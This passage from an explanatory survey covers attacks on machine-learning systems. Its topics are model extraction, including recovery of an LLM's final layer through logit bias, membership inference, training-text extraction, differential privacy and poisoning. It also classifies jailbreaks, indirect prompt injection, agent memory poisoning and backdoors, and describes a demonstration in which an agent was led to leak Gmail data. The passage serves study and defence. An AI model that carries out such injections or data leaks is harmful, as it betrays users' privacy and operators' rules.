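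Their strongest defence is designed for a thief who fits polynomials. It computes the noise from the whole set of queries so that the thief picks a polynomial of too high a degree, which can make the copy's error many times larger than the error honest users see. The provider has to know the thief's method and see all the queries before answering any, which is impossible if the thief waits for each answer before sending the next query. The proofs also assume that thieves and honest users send the same kinds of queries. That assumption is pessimistic but plausible, since *Caliber* (2026), which deals with services that return scores, assumes that a provider can't reliably tell copying from heavy legitimate use.

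### Reading the last layer of a language model

Large language models are too big to copy by solving equations, but part of one has the same weakness as the four-word filter. At each step, the model condenses the text so far into h numbers and multiplies them by a matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each possible next token. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so the scores can vary in only a few thousand independent ways.

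If a model has three tokens and h = 1, three prompts might return the scores (2, 4, −2), (1, 2, −1) and (−3, −6, 3). All are multiples of (1, 2, −1), so the attacker learns that h is 1 and that W is (1, 2, −1) times an unknown factor. For a real model, the attacker collects score lists for more than h random prompts and counts how many independent directions they span. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose h is 2,048, and the count stopped growing at 2,048 even as they sent more prompts.

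Commercial services returned log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, but they let users add a bias to chosen tokens, so an attacker could push any token into the top few and work out its score. With OpenAI's approval, the researchers recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity like the unknown factor above. They found the h of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

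One layer is a small part of a model and is not enough to run a chatbot. It is valuable mainly because h gives a rough idea of the model's total size. A competitor would gain much more from distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. Wang, Yang and Ding rebuilt text classifiers based on language models, with similar accuracy, using queries amounting to only 5% of the original training set. Hiding the model's scores doesn't prevent distillation. According to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026), training on text a model has written transfers its abilities better than training on its scores does.

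### Was this record in the training data?

In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn the simplest secret about D, whether it contains a particular record. This can be sensitive in itself, for example if D contains only records of patients with one disease.

Training lowers the loss on the records in D, so a low loss suggests that a record is a member of D. The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the loss is below a fixed threshold, but some records have a low loss even if the model never trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the question as a hypothesis test between a model trained with the record and one trained without it. For any given rate of false alarms, the best test compares the probability of the evidence under the two hypotheses.

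Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, estimates these probabilities by training many shadow models, which imitate the target, half of them with the record and half without. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the confidence p in the record's correct label and computes φ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve. The attacker then computes φ for the real model and takes the ratio

$$\Lambda=\frac{\text{density of }\varphi\text{ under training with the record}}{\text{density of }\varphi\text{ under training without it}}$$

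Suppose all the bell curves have a standard deviation of 1, and compare two messages:

| Message | Average φ without it | Average φ with it | φ of the real model | Confidence | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical spam | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 98.9% | 20 |
| odd but wanted e-mail | −3 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 90 |

A confidence of 50% in the correct label for the odd e-mail is much stronger evidence of membership than near-certainty about the typical spam. A model that had not trained on the odd e-mail would almost certainly misclassify it, while models classify typical spam with nearly the same confidence whether or not they trained on it. An attack that uses a loss threshold would still rank the typical spam as the likelier member, because its loss is lower.

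### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini, Chien and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes some people completely, while the second is useless.

On a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the crude loss attack was right about membership 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were. The attack was good at identifying images that had not been in the training set, which does not harm anyone's privacy.

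For this reason, they recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack finds) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly flags as members). Suppose an attacker has 10,000 medical records, 100 of which were in D. An attack that finds 60% of members and wrongly flags 40% of non-members flags 60 members and 3,960 others, so only about 1.5% of the flagged records are members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, LiRA found 8.4% of the members and the loss attack found none. With LiRA's rates, the attacker would flag about eight members and ten others, so nearly half of the flagged records would be members.

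### Membership inference on language models

LiRA needs many shadow models, and training even one large language model is expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the attack on smaller models. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, each on a random half of a fixed pool of documents, and used 128 of them as shadow models in each attack.

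The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through about 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70 and did not rise steadily with model size. Repeating the training data made the attack stronger. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Documents seen late in training were also easier to identify than those seen early.

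Even LiRA's most confident guesses were often wrong. Of the 1,000 documents it rated most likely to be members, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance. A real attacker could hardly train 128 copies of a commercial model, so Hayes and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit for attacks that use less compute. They measured this limit on models with at most a billion parameters, and the limit for larger models is unknown.

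Faulty tests had made some attacks that need less computation appear to do better, with AUCs around 0.8. One popular test, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. By telling old articles from new ones, a classifier that only counted words, without querying a language model, found 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed this clue by taking a model saved partway through training and comparing texts already used to train it with texts due later in the same shuffled sequence. On Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

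Membership inference can work somewhat better on data that developers select with care. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and matched members to non-members in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. Two attacks reached the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with the text's size after ordinary file compression. It scored 0.59 on data from the first stage of training and 0.78 on data from the middle stage, which includes a set of curated maths problems. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched members and non-members, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, so a careless comparison can change a result by more than most attacks gain over chance.

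Those attacks need the model's loss or token probabilities, which many commercial services hide. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses only the text a model writes. It reports finding 42% of members on average at a 5% false-positive rate on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku. The companies haven't published their training data, so outsiders can't confirm which texts are members. The 42% is also well below what counting words achieved on WikiMIA. The result is hard to interpret without evidence that a classifier with no access to the models fails on the same texts.

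### Other secrets in the training data

Researchers distinguish several attacks on D by the kind of secret:

| Attack | Secret | Example with a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| membership inference | whether a known record is in D | was this invitation in the training mail? |
| attribute inference | a missing detail of a partly known record | who sent the invitation? |
| property inference | a fact about D as a whole | what share of the mail came from hospitals? |
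| model inversion | what a typical case of a class looks like | what does spam look like to the filter? |
| reconstruction or extraction | the contents of a record | what did one message say? |

Inversion reveals what a model associates with a class but, unlike reconstruction, does not necessarily recover training data. To invert the four-word filter, the attacker looks for the message with the highest spam score, which contains "winner" and "prize" and neither of the other words. Four of the ten training messages match this description, but the attacker would get the same answer even if no training message had contained both words.

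Reconstruction recovers an actual training record. The centre of the machine detector described earlier is the mean of 95 readings, so an attacker who knows the centre and 94 of the readings can calculate the last one. If the centre is 0 and the 94 known readings add up to −2.1, the missing reading is 2.1.

Researchers usually test a language model for extraction by giving it the first 50 tokens of a training text and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers extracted long, nearly verbatim passages from commercial models, and in a few cases whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They mostly picked books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised, so the results show that famous texts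 can be extracted, but not how often extraction succeeds on other texts.

If a model outputs a long passage verbatim, that is strong evidence that the passage was in its training data. But a passage can be in the training data and still be impractical to extract. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 members that LiRA, a membership inference attack, had correctly identified. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

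*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) proves that a model can resist membership inference and still be vulnerable to extraction. This can happen when text is repeated. If a phone number appears in 1,000 documents, removing any one of them hardly changes the model, so nobody can tell whether that document was in D, yet the model may output the number when prompted.

### What differential privacy guarantees

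Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. A training procedure M, which must involve some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Take S to be all the models for which some membership test answers "member". If the record is in D, the left side is the test's true-positive rate, and if it is not in D′, the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. So for every test,

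$$\text{true-positive rate}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta$$

At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no test can find more than about 2.7% of the members, plus δ. The limit holds even if the attacker has unlimited queries or has stolen w. At the same ε, with δ = 0, a test could still reach 73% average accuracy, which is another reason to look at low false-positive rates.

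A designer can make the detector meet the definition by adding random noise to its centre, the mean of the 95 readings. If readings must lie between −10 and 10, changing one of them moves the mean by at most 20/95, or 0.21. Adding noise with an average size of 0.21, drawn from a Laplace distribution, gives ε = 1. This noise is small for a detector that flags readings more than 3 from the centre. But an attacker who tries to calculate the missing reading must multiply the noisy centre by 95, so the result is off by 20 on average, which is useless for a number between −10 and 10. For neural networks, the standard method limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise at every training step, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

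The guarantee weakens as ε grows. The 2020 US census used ε = 19.61, according to NIST, and e^19.61 is about 330 million, so the inequality rules out almost nothing. The true leakage may be far smaller than such a bound allows, and NIST recommends measuring it by attacking the model. Differential privacy protects the records but doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model, so the five queries would copy a privately trained four-word filter just as easily. It also doesn't reliably hide facts about D as a whole, since those don't depend on any one record.

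The same stability limits poisoning, because each planted record is one training record. When k records change, the factor in the bound is e^(kε) instead of e^ε. Suppose a filter trained with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 has a 1% chance of blocking a certain invitation when its data are clean. Ten planted messages can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, and 30 to at most 20%. With 46 or more, the bound exceeds 99%, so it guarantees almost nothing. Souly and colleagues found 250 planted documents sufficient for a simple backdoor. Keeping the factor at 2.7 against that many would require an ε of 0.004, far stricter than anything in common use.

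### Poisoning the data to learn a secret

An attacker who can also plant training examples can make other people's records easier to detect. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, show how with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the majority label of the k most similar training examples. Take k = 3 and suppose the attacker wants to know whether a certain message, labeled "wanted", is in D. The attacker plants one copy labeled "wanted", one labeled "spam", and a very slightly different version labeled "spam". Then the attacker asks the classifier about the message:

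| Is the message in D? | Three nearest examples | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | wanted, spam, and the real message (wanted) | wanted |
| no | wanted, spam, and the altered version (spam) | spam |

If no other training message is closer to the real record than the altered version is, one query shows with certainty whether the real record is in the training data. The attacker needs that record's presence to change the classifier's answer as much as possible, so planting many copies with the right label would be a mistake. The classifier would then answer "wanted" whether or not the record was there.

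Neural networks don't allow such a simple trick, so Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues added copies of the target image to the training data, all with the same wrong label, which makes the correctly labeled original an outlier. For one picture of a ship, the model's confidence in the right label was between 99.99% and 100% with the picture in the training data and between 99.98% and 100% without it. After 16 mislabeled copies were added, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% with the picture and between 0% and 2.4% without it, so any confidence above 2.4% meant the picture was in the training data.

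Across 250 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, eight copies per image raised LiRA's true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The privacy loss increases most for people with unremarkable records. For the 5% of images that were hardest to identify, four copies raised the rate from 0.1% to 43%. With enough copies, the attack also needed less computation, because a single threshold on the model's confidence worked nearly as well as 128 shadow models. However, the attacker must already have the record, or one much like it, before training starts. Attacking all 250 images at once also lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 88%, a visible sign of the attack.

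Poisoning also helped with extraction. The researchers hid a six-digit number in the training text of a language model and ranked all possible numbers by the probability the model gave them. An attacker guessing in that order needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the hidden number without poisoning, and 230 with 64 planted sentences.

These results matter for organisations that pool their data. Hospitals, for example, can use cryptography to train a joint model without showing each other their records, but the cryptography doesn't stop a participant from contributing poisoned data. When one party supplied half of the data and gave all its images the same label, LiRA's true-positive rate on the other party's images rose from 9% to 16%, again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

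Differential privacy still holds here, because its definition covers every pair of datasets, including those an attacker has partly written. At ε = 1, no number of planted copies can raise the true-positive rate above 0.27%, plus δ, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The same bound can also be used to audit a training procedure. If an attack finds 59% of members at that false-positive rate, the procedure's ε must have been at least 6.4, given a negligible δ. The same attack without poisoning shows only that ε was at least 4.2.

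## Classifying attacks by all three axes, including attacks on language models

In their survey, Biggio and Roli drew two of the axes as a grid, with the security violation along the top and the attacker's influence down the side. An attacker who controls only test data can violate integrity by evasion, and confidentiality by querying a model to copy it or to reconstruct what it has learned. An attacker who controls training data can violate integrity with backdoors and similar poisoning, and availability with poisoning that maximizes the error rate. Biggio and Roli put only a dash in the cells for attacks on availability through test data and attacks on confidentiality through training data.

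Researchers have since filled both empty cells. Inputs that waste computation, which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2020, attack availability at test time. NIST now lists them as energy-latency attacks that need only query access. The poisoning that Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues used in 2022 to expose other people's records attacks confidentiality through training data. The dashes therefore reflected what researchers had concentrated on. Unlike a list of known attacks, the grid had a place for both attacks before they became well known.

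### Eight attacks on three axes

The third axis, capacity, doesn't reduce to a few labels, so the table describes it in words.

| Attack | Security violation | Attacker capacity | Attacker influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| spam dictionary attack | availability | can send mail the filter will train on; needs about 1% of the training messages | training data |
| image perturbation | integrity | anything from full knowledge to queries only; may change each pixel slightly | test inputs |
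| pretraining backdoor | integrity | can publish web pages; needs about 250 documents for a simple backdoor | training data, then test inputs |
| computation-wasting input | availability | can send queries, or edit a page the model reads | test inputs |
| training-text extraction | confidentiality | can send many queries; often knows how the text begins | test inputs |
| jailbreak | misuse, or integrity of the owner's rules | is a user; sends queries, sometimes after practising on an open model | test inputs |
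| indirect prompt injection | depends on the planted instruction | can edit something the model will read, but not the user's request | test inputs |
| poisoning of an agent's memory | usually integrity | can get text into the agent's stored notes | stored text, between training and test |

The dictionary attack, the image perturbation and the extraction of training text are easy to classify. The backdoor is harder. If a model answers a trigger phrase with gibberish, the attack fits integrity best, although one could call it an availability attack because it denies service to whoever typed the phrase. Everyone else's service stays normal and the attacker picks the occasion, as the constraint in the integrity formula describes. NIST's index also lists backdoors in generative models under integrity and privacy, not availability. On influence, NIST calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature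 that require control of both training and test data. Poisoning to expose a record also has two stages, but the attacker's later query can be an ordinary input.

The rows also overlap because their names describe different kinds of things. "Computation-wasting" describes an effect, "indirect" describes a route, and "memory poisoning" describes what the attacker alters. For example, the decoy puzzles that Kumar and colleagues planted in web pages are both computation-wasting inputs and indirect prompt injections. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the same problem with the two most common names. "Poisoning" can refer to pretraining data, tool descriptions, memory or monitoring logs, and a prompt injection can come from the user, a retrieved page, a stored note or the output of a tool.

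### Instructions and data in one channel

The four-word filter treats a message only as data and checks it for four words, so a sentence telling the filter to let the message through would have no effect. A language model that sorts mail receives its owner's instructions and the message as one sequence of tokens, so a sentence in the message can change how the model sorts it. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

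A language model with parameters w gives the answer f_w(s, q, z), where s is the owner's standing instructions, q is the user's request and z is the outside text that the model reads for the task. The attacker writes q in a direct attack and z in an indirect prompt injection. Both attacks are exploratory because they leave w unchanged.

The security violation depends on the instructions in z. They may be to give a false summary, to stop using the search tool, or to send the user's files to a stranger, so NIST lists indirect prompt injection under integrity, availability and privacy. Papers that choose one label disagree. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt injection as an attack on confidentiality. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that 30 of the 37 works it compares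 aim at integrity, mostly by hijacking the actions or goals of an agent, meaning a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Neither label fits the attack in general, because the attacker chooses the objective A separately for each planted text.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in z would also make it less useful. Suppose a user asks an assistant to deal with the tasks in an e-mail, and the e-mail asks for an invoice to be forwarded to an outside address. The assistant should forward the invoice if the user's manager wrote the e-mail, and refuse if a thief wrote the same words. A model given only the text has the same input in both cases, so no amount of training can teach it to distinguish the two, as with the spam message that used none of the four words. The designer has to supply another feature, such as a reliable record of who wrote the text.

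### Attacks without a single correct answer

The robust risk compares a model's answer with the correct label y, but a request for a summary has many acceptable answers, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Villa and colleagues represent the standard for judging answers by a predicate φ, which is true when a result is correct, useful and harmless. They say that nobody can implement φ, and that users, developers and regulators may each want a different φ.

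Experimenters replace φ with a judge, which may be a person, another model or a simple rule. According to NIST, some attacks search for prompts that make the answer begin with agreement, but an answer can begin that way and contain nothing useful. Imperfect judges distort the results most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose an attack works in 2% of attempts, and the judge recognises 90% of the real successes but also counts 5% of the failures as successes. The measured success rate will be 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the reported successes will be false.

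Searching makes this worse, since an attacker who optimises against a judge also finds the judge's mistakes. If an attack never works on some request but the attacker tries 100 wordings, the same judge will report at least one success with probability 99.4%, assuming its mistakes are independent. Attacks on agents are often easier to score, because the log records whether the agent sent the e-mail or deleted the file.

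### When the attacker is the user

A jailbreak can be written as an evasion attack. Let T be the requests that the owner wants the model to refuse, let the correct label for each be "refuse", and let a(x) be a rewording that still asks for the same thing. The integrity formula then applies unchanged, and Villa and colleagues list jailbreaks under integrity. Wang and Luan group them with poisoning.

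NIST's separate misuse category is useful because jailbreaks and spam involve people in different roles. When spam gets through, the recipient sees it and may report it. The person who jailbreaks a chatbot wants the answer, so no user has a reason to complain, and the harm falls on outsiders. The attacker also needs more than an error. An answer that neither refuses nor helps would count as a mistake under the zero-one loss, but it is useless to the attacker. As with spam, Φ has no distance limit.

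Not every attack by a user is misuse. A user can also try to extract the owner's hidden instructions, which violates confidentiality, or make an agent run harmful commands on the company's database, which NIST counts as an integrity violation. The classification therefore has to record the attacker's position, meaning who they are in relation to the system, separately from the violation.

### Stored memory and retrieved documents

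Many assistants keep notes from earlier conversations or look up documents before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who changes the notes or documents does not change D or w, but can affect many later answers.

Suppose a mail assistant runs the four-word filter and also keeps a list of trusted senders, whose messages get 3 points off their score. A spammer who tricks the assistant into adding an address to the list can then send the message with "winner" and "prize" from that address. It scores 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and gets through. Any other message from that address would also get through, because no message scores more than 2.5 before the deduction. The weights haven't changed, so the attack is exploratory strictly by the definition, but its effects are those of a causative attack because the damage outlasts the input that caused it. The owner can repair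 the damage by deleting the address from the list, without retraining anything.

The same ambiguity exists in nearest-neighbour classification, one of the oldest learning methods. The classifier trains only by storing examples, and it uses them for every prediction. Adding an entry to its store is poisoning. A language model that looks up the most similar documents before answering works in much the same way, so its document store plays part of the role of D.

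*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls attacks at this middle stage context-time attacks. It studies models that make predictions about a table after reading a set of labeled rows, the context, without changing their weights. A context-time attack targets those rows, and a test-time attack targets the row to be predicted. In one context-time attack, the attacker cannot invent rows or alter labels but can influence which genuine rows the model reads, so that the sample no longer represents P. Context-time attacks should need less computation than ordinary poisoning, because the attacker can score a candidate set of rows without retraining the model.

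With a middle row for stored or retrieved text and a column for misuse, the grid has twelve cells and an example for each:

| Where the attacker acts | Integrity | Availability | Confidentiality | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training data or parameters | backdoors, targeted poisoning | dictionary attack | poisoning that exposes other people's records | fine-tuning that removes refusals |
| text the model stores or looks up | false notes, poisoned documents | planted decoy puzzles | planted instructions to leak a user's data | jailbreaks that arrive in a document |
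| the current input | evasion | computation-wasting inputs | text extraction, model copying | jailbreaks |

A second way to repair the influence axis is to split it into two questions: where the attacker inserts something and when it takes effect. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) does this for 284 attacks on agents, collected from 98 sources. In evasion, insertion and activation happen together. In 13 cases, the attacker altered the model's weights or a similar component, and the attack took effect only when triggered. In ten, the attacker wrote to the agent's memory, and the attack began when the agent recalled the entry. Of the 34 attacks the paper classes as memory or document poisoning, 31 took effect on retrieval or recall. A test that checks an agent's answer right after the malicious text arrives would miss those 31.

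### The proposed replacements

The 2025 NIST taxonomy keeps the violation axis and has separate branches for predictive models, such as spam filters, and generative models. Only the generative branch includes misuse. That branch also has a capability called resource control, the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will read while it works. This distinguishes the author of a poisoned page from the user who types a prompt, which the old exploratory category did not do. NIST notes that generative models may also do predictive tasks, so a company that uses a language model as its spam filter has to consult both branches.

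Villa and colleagues borrow security games from cryptography. They describe any AI system by two procedures, one that learns a model from data and one that computes a result from a prompt and a context. A set of switches specifies whether the attacker can inject data during learning, inject text at the time of use, see the model's weights, or only query the model. The attacker wins by producing a result that makes the security property φ false. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are all expressed as conditions in φ.

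The benefit is that proofs can be built from parts. If φ requires a result to be both helpful and harmless, and an attacker can break the first requirement with a probability of at most 1% and the second with at most 2%, the attacker can break φ with a probability of at most 3%. A designer can therefore assign each requirement to a separate module. In cryptography, anyone can check whether the attacker won, for example by comparing a guessed key with the real one, but here that check requires φ. The game is useful for reasoning about designs, but it doesn't provide a way to measure them. It also leaves out grey-box attackers, who are probably the most common kind in practice.

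The proposal also classifies attacks by whether the attacker is a user, a third party or a supplier, and by persistence. Of the six attacks that Villa and colleagues compare, the two that change training data are persistent and the four that work through prompts are transient. Memory poisoning does not fit this pattern because it works through text at the time of use but persists. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, account for this by naming where the change persists, such as the session, the document index, the agent's memory or the channel that delivers software updates. A defender then knows what to clean. Their list of goals mixes persistence and gaining extra privileges with stealing data and fraud, and they have to divide it afterwards into goals that enable an attack and goals that cause the harm.

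In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that sorting attacks by type doesn't show a designer where to put a defence. A perturbation computed from a model's gradients and a false document in an agent's memory may both count as "adversarial inputs", but the first must be fixed in the model and the second in the software that manages memory. Chu instead classifies attacks by seven layers of an agent, from the underlying model up to governance, and by four time scales, from a single model call to attacks that build up across sessions or lie dormant in the model's weights. Plotting 116 papers on this grid gave 144 placements, only nine of which concern slow attacks on the top three layers. Seven of the 28 cells contain no published defence, and three of those seven contain documented attacks. Chu placed all the papers alone and did not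 measure whether a second person would agree, so the broad pattern deserves more trust than any single cell.

Truong-Le and colleagues sort by mechanism, and each attack gets one class:

| Class | What the attack depends on | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| tool and action layer | misleading descriptions or behaviour of the agent's tools | 70 |
| prompt injection and action hijacking | the model's confusion of data with instructions | 57 |
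| skills and supply chain | malicious add-ons, packages or other components | 51 |
| memory and document poisoning | false content in stored text | 34 |
| computer use and coding | the agent's power to run commands or control a browser | 24 |
| backdoors | a planted trigger | 19 |
| multi-agent attacks | messages that spread from agent to agent | 18 |
| goal and planning manipulation | the way the agent breaks a task into steps | 11 |

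Each class must name the decisive cause. Instructions hidden in a web page count as prompt injection, but an attack that can't work without a lasting entry in memory counts as memory poisoning. Two people applied these classes independently and agreed on 79% of the 159 attacks they compared, out of 367 different attacks they had listed between them before settling their differences. They agreed fairly well on an attack's class but much less on what counts as a separate attack. The numbers in the table therefore depend heavily on how the authors split and merged cases, and they measure research attention, not how often anyone carries out each attack.

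The choice of scheme changes where the three awkward attacks end up:

| Scheme | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection | Poisoned memory or documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | misuse | integrity, availability or privacy | poisoned documents are a form of indirect prompt injection |
| Villa and colleagues | integrity, transient | confidentiality, transient | no entry |
| Chu | model layer | tool layer | memory layer, across sessions |
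| Truong-Le and colleagues | outside the scheme unless an agent acts on it | its own class | its own class |

### Long lists and the benchmark audit

Security teams mostly use longer lists of categories than these schemes contain. MITRE sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are the goals of each stage, such as collecting data or gaining privileges, and techniques, which are the specific actions used to reach those goals. OWASP, a foundation for software security, publishes a top-ten list of risks for language models. The 2026 edition includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, meaning that an agent has more power than its task needs. *OllamaDrama* (2026) uses such categories to sort attacks on a honeypot, a decoy system left exposed online to see who would attack it. These lists are organised by action, and logs record an attacker's actions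 but not usually the attacker's objective or knowledge.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into 507 categories. That number overstates the variety of known attacks, because 77 of the categories are methods for finding attacks and 106 are additions for attacks that none of the papers mentioned. The categories exclude poisoning and backdoors. One well-known method, which searches for a string of tokens that defeats a model's refusals, appears under 29 names in 376 papers.

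They then placed the 507 categories in a grid of four targets and six techniques. The targets are getting round safety rules, hijacking tools, stealing information and disrupting the service. Each technique corresponds to the defence it bypasses. Three leading benchmarks for comparing models and defences cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. None of the six benchmarks in the wider check tests for disruption of the service.

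The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight. Coverage is about 80% if cells are weighted by the number of attack categories they contain, because the benchmarks test what researchers study most, and three quarters of the categories concern safety rules. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because research attention is a poor guide to danger. Equal weighting is reasonable for finding neglected areas, but it counts a cell with one obscure attack as much as a cell with 125.

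The grid also handles theft by indirect prompt injection inconsistently. Two of the benchmarks test it, and the audit counts them as covering that cell, but none of the 507 categories is in it. This is probably because a rule puts any attack that makes the model act, rather than only write, under hijacking. An agent that e-mails a user's files to a thief has both leaked data and acted, so the grid counts the same attack in two places. Even so, the audit replaced a vague suspicion about benchmarks with specific missing tests, which it could identify because it had both a list and a pair of axes.

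Classifying attacks by axes lets a designer write down Φ and A, and so calculate the worst case or say which assumption a defence relies on. The axes also apply to attacks that nobody has yet tried. But a label such as "integrity, test time, query access" fits a blurred photograph, a man in a wig and an instruction hidden in a web page, and no single defence stops all three. A list of attacks separates them, and a team can check each entry against its own system, but the list needs constant revision.

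### Two thefts of data

A demonstration by the security company Check Point is a good test of the classification because it involved several components. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, ChatGPT ran code for different accounts in containers that could not communicate directly but could all reach one internal service, where one account could leave text that another could read. The attacker stored instructions in the service and got the victim to use a prompt or shared conversation that directed the agent to them. While answering an ordinary question, the agent fetched data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it where the attacker could collect it. OpenAI has closed this path.

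The attack violated confidentiality, and because the secret was in neither D nor w, the violation falls under NIST's wider definition of privacy for generative models. The attack was targeted at whoever used the prompt. The attacker needed an account, some knowledge of the internal service and a way to reach the victim, but no knowledge of the weights. The influence was exploratory, and the middle row of the twelve-cell grid is the closest fit because the instructions stayed in shared storage until the agent read them. The three axes leave out that half of the flaw was an ordinary failure to keep accounts separate. A layered scheme like Chu's would record this, which matters because OpenAI could block the attack without changing the model.

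This was a demonstration by researchers. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported four attacks on AI agents within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory, and these were also researchers' demonstrations. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against agents. This is evidence of intent, but it does not show how often such attacks succeed.

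The second theft was real. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency disclosed the country's first breach of personal data by an AI agent (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*). The breach doesn't belong in the grid as an attack on machine learning, because the thief used the agent as a tool to steal stored data. If the thief first had to bypass the agent's own restrictions, that step was a jailbreak and belongs under misuse, with test-time influence and a user as the attacker. The theft itself is an ordinary computer security violation, as it would be if a person had typed every command.
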